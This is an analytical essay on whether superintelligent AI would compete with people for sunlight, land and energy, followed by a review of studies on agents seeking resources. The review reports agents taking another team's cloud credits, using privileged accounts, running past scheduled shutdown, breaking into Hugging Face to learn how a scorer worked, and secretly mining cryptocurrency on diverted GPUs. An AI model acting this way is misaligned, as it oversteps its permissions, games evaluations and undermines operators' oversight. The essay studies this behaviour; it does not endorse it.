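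Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, and the Earth blocks a small disc of it. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, its share is

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An agent that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and keep nearly all the light.

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that a superintelligence would not spare Earth its sunlight, in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares the agent to Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 unless he wants to, even though he could easily afford it.

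Yudkowsky also considers whether superintelligent agents might settle for a few gigawatts each. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with one solar panel, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that persist with hard problems, and he expects such AIs to have goals that a little more energy would always help them achieve.

The comparison with Arnault is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system is enough to protect people. The claim about persistence is weaker, because a system can work extremely hard on a proof and stop when it has finished. Commercial pressure for persistence doesn't by itself produce a goal that needs all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that one agent with an open-ended goal would be enough to take the remaining sunlight, and that even a lazy agent might build a less lazy one to do its work.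 That is a good reason not to rely on every agent being modest, though other agents might stop one that isn't.

### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Soares's post that the argument leaves out how little an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guesses that doing so would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The main drawback of keeping the Earth livable would be slower building at the start, and he expects the delay to be closer to a month than a year.

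*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise puts the delay at probably less than a month and the loss at well under a billionth. Ord's figure for the expansion of the universe supports this, since a month's delay would put only about one galaxy in 60 billion out of reach.

Keeping only the people alive would take even less energy than preserving the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. This is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing their food would take much more.

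An agent that cared even slightly about people might accept such a small loss. Christiano points out that humans spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things most of them hardly care about. But a commenter on *Notes on fatalities* argued that caring a little about something doesn't mean spending a little on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an agent might prefer a billionth of the reachable universe, which could be several whole galaxies, to the Earth.

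The reply in the thread was that people don't generally reason like this. Even someone who wanted to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. An AI might be similar if it has something like a reluctance to harm those who already exist, but not if it cares only about how matter ends up. The cost estimates can't settle which is the case, but they show that a small difference in motivation could decide the outcome.

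Protecting farmland might slow AIs as a whole very little but still put one of them at a serious disadvantage. If several AIs are fighting for control, the one that builds a few days faster may take nearly everything. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason people would die after an AI takeover. *Notes on fatalities* names impatience as another reason why slight concern for people might not be enough to protect them. It guesses that, if misaligned AIs took over, there would be a 25% chance of industrial expansion killing a large share of humanity. These are guesses by people who have thought about the subject, and no data exist to check them against.

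### Why trade may not pay for food

Perhaps people could get their sunlight through trade. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which without trade takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

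This is called comparative advantage. It does not guarantee people a place in an economy of superior machines, because the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians survive. It shows that they gain from trading, but not that their work will buy enough to eat. When motor vehicles arrived, horses could still pull carts, but many no longer earned the cost of their hay.

Land shows how this could happen to people. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. With solar panels on half of that area, turning 20% of the light into electricity, it would supply

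2,000 × 10⁷ × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 watts

This would run 16 H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, they would bring in about $44 an hour, or $384,000 a year if rented continuously. American farmers pay roughly $80 a year to rent the same area of cropland.

Land is so cheap now because chips are scarce, and nearly all of the $384,000 would go to whoever supplied the chips and buildings. If machines learned to make chips very cheaply, land and energy could become the scarce inputs, and people would have to outbid the machines for fields. The $384,000 far overestimates future rents, since plentiful chips would also make computing cheaper. Solar farms would also presumably fill the deserts first. By the same calculation, the Sahara alone could supply about five times the power humanity now uses, enough for a little over two years of growth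 at one doubling a year.

People who owned the land could grow richer by collecting the higher rent, but only as long as the machines, or a government able to control the machines, respected their ownership. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that cooperation may be the best way for a machine to get resources from people, but only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### Electricity bills, water and laptops

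Data centres already compete with households for electricity, although people decide which data centres to build and what to run in them. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. This is less than 2% of the world's electricity, and some of it is used for purposes other than AI. But data centres cluster in a few regions, where they use a much larger share of the electricity.

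One such region is in the eastern United States, where the grid operator PJM serves about 67 million people. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price was $29 per megawatt-day in the year to May 2025, and $329 in the year that began in June 2026. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $7.3 billion of the latest year's cost, a little under half, to data centres. That is about $110 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. PJM expected the latest increase, from $270 to $329, to add 1–5% to some customers' bills.

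Others dispute how much data centres have contributed to rising bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that prices had generally risen less in states where electricity demand had grown fastest since 2019. They attributed much of the national rise to other costs, such as replacing old power lines and recovering from storms and wildfires.

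Both findings could be correct. When a grid has spare capacity, a new customer helps pay for existing lines and power stations, which lowers everyone else's share, but when capacity is short and slow to build, the added demand raises the price for everyone. The monitor's estimate also includes data centres that PJM expected but that companies might never build. Regulators can also change who pays, and in January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates that cover the cost of supplying its data centres.

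The national figures for water are less alarming. American data centres used about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. American farms withdraw that much for irrigation in about four hours. Generating the data centres' electricity used roughly twelve times as much water as cooling them, so estimates depend heavily on whether they include it. But shortages are local, and in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

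The effect is easiest to see in memory prices. At the late 2026 average of $1.90 per gigabit, the 16 gigabytes of memory in an ordinary laptop would cost its maker about $243. Orders from AI companies account for much of the steep price rise over the previous year, but manufacturers had also cut investment after prices collapsed in 2023, which left less capacity when demand returned.

These cases support the claim that machines and people need some of the same resources. They are weak evidence that this overlap threatens human survival, because prices have risen most for something people can postpone buying, and food and drinking water have barely been affected.

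### Losing access without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose access to basic resources even if no AI tried to seize power. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce food and housing largely because people spend their earnings on them. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have more reason to serve whoever had the money instead.

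In the milder version, people might still live comfortably on investments or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment and medicines might become very cheap while food and heating became unaffordable, for example if chips became plentiful while land remained scarce.

Rising wages would be poor evidence that people were safe. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before machines can do everything.

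Governments could tax the machines' owners and give people the money. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments now depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, and would have less reason to look after them if AI supplied both. This is plausible as a long-term pressure, but governments support many people who pay little tax, such as pensioners. Those people can usually vote, so the outcome depends largely on whether elections would still decide what governments did.

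*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Halts on new data centres in parts of the United States show that people can still refuse to give up land and electricity when they notice what they would lose. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition between companies and countries makes such refusals hard to keep up.

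### What would settle it

Economists could measure the present overlap by comparing regions that gained large data centres with similar regions that didn't, treating regions with spare grid capacity separately from those without it. They would track household bills, water prices and farmland rents for several years. If prices rose at first and fell back once new supply arrived, the conflict would come mostly from the time it takes to build that supply. If prices rose and stayed high, data centres and households would be competing for something whose supply can't easily be increased by spending more money.

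How much machine and human needs overlap in the future depends heavily on when machines could leave Earth. Engineers could compare the full cost of computing in orbit and on the ground, including launch, repairs and the radiators needed to shed heat. If computing in orbit became cheaper while machines still used only a small part of the Earth's land and energy, they would have a reason to move away from the resources people need. If it stayed more expensive until machines had filled the deserts and approached the limit on waste heat, the overlap would be large when it mattered most.

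It is harder to test whether an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to spare people. Researchers could give AI agents tasks in which protecting a bystander reduces the reward by a tiny fraction, then vary that fraction, the time pressure and the number of rivals. If agents protected the bystander only when they had no rivals, that would support Christiano's worry about conflict. Good behaviour in such tests would be weaker evidence about a far more powerful system, especially if the agents could tell they were being tested.

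## Which resources current AI agents have sought

Language models that can run programs and use accounts sometimes take things nobody told them to take. If they do this because some resources are useful for almost any goal, we would expect them to take money and compute. But they may take only what their current task requires.

To test convergence itself, researchers would also have to vary the final goal while keeping the environment the same, because an agent that takes money for one task shows only that money helps with that task.

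### Scores that rise and fall

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a test with 76 tasks in six groups. The groups include evading shutdown, hacking and deception, but none is about acquiring resources. A judge model scores what the tested model writes, so the test doesn't show what that model would do.

Training can greatly change how often a model reasons instrumentally. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gave the same tasks to 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. A judge found instrumental reasoning in 25.0% of answers from the first version, which had learned by imitating examples. The share rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for correct answers to problems such as maths and coding. By the end of training it had fallen to 11.8%.

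A second judge disagreed with the first on almost half of the answers at the peak, so that figure is uncertain, but the judges agreed much more often about the final version. The study varies training rather than the goal, and suggests that more training towards a goal doesn't always lead to more instrumental reasoning.

### A shortfall of 500 credits

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models as agents on seven office-style tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that normally broke a rule. In one task, a team was running out of cloud credits and the agent could take some from another team. In another, it could submit a job to the GPUs under an account with more privileges than its own. Other shortcuts involved overriding maintenance controls or keeping a machine running after its scheduled shutdown.

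The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of these cases, and only one of them, the cloud credits task, was about acquiring a resource. The other four tasks, including the GPU task, produced 13 cases in 960 runs.

Each task came in eight versions, with 210 runs of each version across all tasks and models. These are the results for six of them, some worked out from the percentage differences in the paper:

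| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut most often when they couldn't finish the task without it, but still in only 37 of 210 runs. They almost never took it when they had permission but no use for it. An agent that wanted resources in general would have had a reason to take another team's credits even then, because the credits could have been useful later.

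The amounts in one run fit the same pattern. The model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after using the approved methods, and it moved 500 credits from the other team, with no reserve in case costs rose again. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The seven tasks had different objectives, but each also had its own environment and shortcut. An agent short of credits, for example, couldn't choose GPU time instead, so we can't tell whether agents with different goals would have sought the same resource. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also say that this kind of evidence doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals.

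### Ten jobs for a system administrator

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested more broadly, for resource-seeking of any kind. Seven models maintained a Linux computer, and a judge model flagged anything the seven models did beyond what the work required. Across 2,800 tasks, the average rate was 0.87% for acquiring resources and 2.38% for changing the environment without authorization.

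Even 0.87% may be too high. The category includes collecting unnecessary data as well as hoarding, and the figure is an average of the judge's scores before any human correction. More than half of it comes from GPT-5 mini, which scored 3.7% for acquiring resources but only 0.8% when the judge assessed power-seeking as a whole. When people reviewed the 51 tasks that the judge had flagged for power-seeking of any kind, they agreed with the judge on 40.

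Agents that needed 16 to 20 turns for a task showed power-seeking 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for those that finished in five turns or fewer. Longer tasks might give agents more reason to seek power, but they also give agents more chances to make mistakes. Azarm and colleagues think hallucination may explain the increase for Google's Gemini models.

All the agents did the same ten jobs in the same order, so this study doesn't compare agents with different final goals either.

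### How the test was marked

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators warn that their data missed a small part of the activity, and that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the data.

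Knowing how one cybersecurity test is marked is useful for little besides passing that test. The agents also gained a more general resource, the help of hundreds of other agents. A group that can divide up work and share results could have pursued many other projects, but these agents used most of that help to find ways to pass the same test.

Many of the agents had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete honestly. This resembles the blocked procedures in *Instrumental Choices*, which also led to the most shortcuts. The incident doesn't support convergence across different goals, because the agents' goals were nearly the same. Any theory would predict that agents taking the same broken test would want the same information about it.

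### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest reported case of an agent seeking a general resource is in *Let It Flow* (2025), in which a team linked to Alibaba introduced its agent ROME. The paper describes agents that diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency, though they had not been prompted to do this and their tasks didn't require it. When security alerts appeared, the team first suspected an ordinary security problem, but then found that the alerts coincided with times when an agent was running code.

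An AI system can't open a bank account in its own name, but it can spend cryptocurrency if it has the right digital key. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) points out that cryptocurrency therefore offers agents a way into the economy. If an agent chose to mine cryptocurrency because money would help with its task, this would be a good example of what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot.

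But the team's account doesn't show that. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" without explaining what the money was for. They don't report how much the agents mined or whether the agents tried to spend it, and they include no logs that outsiders could check. They also don't rule out that a hidden instruction in something an agent read caused the mining.

It isn't clear which model was responsible. The paper attributes the incident to reinforcement learning but describes it in a section on preparing training data, a stage at which the team was also running other models.

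An agent can also gather something it has no use for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents moving around a grid reliably fetched a key when they needed it to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agents' behaviour. A model that mines cryptocurrency may similarly have no use for the proceeds. Mining is a common use of hijacked cloud computers, so it probably appears many times in the model's training data, and the model may have copied the pattern.

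### What low rates leave open

These studies mostly measure how often agents break rules. The results would usually leave out an agent that lawfully bought ten times as much compute as it needed, but include one that took exactly what it needed without permission. A low rate of violations may therefore reflect obedience rather than a lack of interest in resources.

These experiments record what agents pursue, which Thorstad distinguishes from what would be useful to them. The credits in *Instrumental Choices* were equally useful to every model, yet the rate of shortcuts ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models' training probably explains much of that difference. When the Gemini models faced blocked procedures again, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

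A complete lack of ability is unlikely to be the explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite self-replication tests, including the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, as evidence that models can acquire resources and deploy compute when prompted or equipped to do so.

Short tasks also give agents little reason to accumulate anything. Suppose an agent needs 20 turns to get a second computer, which then doubles its speed. In a task limited to 25 turns, it has five turns left and does 10 turns' worth of work instead of 25. With 250 turns, it would do 460 turns' worth instead of 250. *SysAdmin* allows 25 turns per task and joins ten tasks into one session, but Azarm and colleagues think instrumental behaviour might appear only in tests lasting days or weeks.

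Some simulations use prompts that suggest the behaviour researchers want to study. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents lose energy whether they move or stay still, and the prompt tells them that they can kill nearby agents to get more. An agent that does so may be trying to survive, or it may just be playing the game as described.

The controlled studies suggest that when today's agents go beyond their instructions, they mostly do so to finish the task they were given. They sometimes take money or compute, but there is little evidence that they build up reserves for unspecified future uses. This is some evidence against a strong drive to accumulate in current models. We can infer much less from it about agents with longer projects, or about whether extra resources would have helped.

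### What would settle it

The most direct test would put agents with many different final goals into one environment and record which resources they sought in common. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) offer a partial template in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They paired many assigned goals with many harmful actions and asked one model whether it would take each action to protect each goal. The model was more likely to choose harm when it considered the goal more important. A similar study could pair goals with resources instead of harmful actions.

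Researchers could build a simulated town with markets for electricity, steel, compute and information, and let agents try to influence members of the town's council. They might assign the agents 40 goals, such as proving theorems, making girders, protecting a marsh and delivering one quart of milk. Most should be goals that someone might really give an agent, though a few could be random, as in Gallow's model.

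Acquiring resources should be legal in the town. Suppose agents acquired resources in only 0.87% of runs, as in *SysAdmin*, and researchers ran each goal 100 times. Even if all 40 goals gave agents exactly the same tendency, the chance of seeing no cases for a particular goal would be

(1 − 0.0087)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42

About 17 of the 40 goals would then seem not to lead to resource-seeking. If agents could acquire resources without breaking rules, there would probably be far more cases to compare.

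The test should count only what agents take beyond their needs. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities, similarly classifies seeking income only to stay alive as self-preservation, and seeking a surplus beyond short-term survival as power-seeking. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) makes the difference easier to see by starting agents in some scenarios with enough energy to survive without drawing on a shared battery. In the town, researchers could likewise start each agent with everything its goal required, then record what else it acquired and whether it ever used the extra resources.

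Some of the goods should be worthless, such as vouchers that no shop accepts. If agents collected these as eagerly as money, habit would explain their behavior better than usefulness would. The instructions should explain how the town works without recommending that agents accumulate anything. Researchers should also check whether each agent discovered that it could get more. In Jaipersaud and Creager's most realistic tests, low rates of harmful action came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, rather than from refusals.

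Each goal should have both a short and a long deadline. If reserves are useful mainly for long projects, agents should accumulate more when they have a thousand days than when they have one. Agents given the milk errand should stop early in both cases, unless they use the extra time to make delivery more certain.

However, an agent's assigned goal may not be its final goal. Forty agents with different instructions might all have the same final goal of following instructions, in which case the test would vary only their tasks. Researchers could instead train copies of one small model to pursue different goals. They would then have to test the copies in unfamiliar settings to see whether each had learned its own goal.

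The premise would gain strong support if most of these copies gathered surplus money and compute, used them, and ignored the vouchers. If each copy gathered only what its own goal required, despite having plenty of time and no rule against taking more, that would be evidence against the prediction that such agents converge on general resources. Researchers could then give some copies extra resources to find out whether the others had missed something useful or had no use for more.
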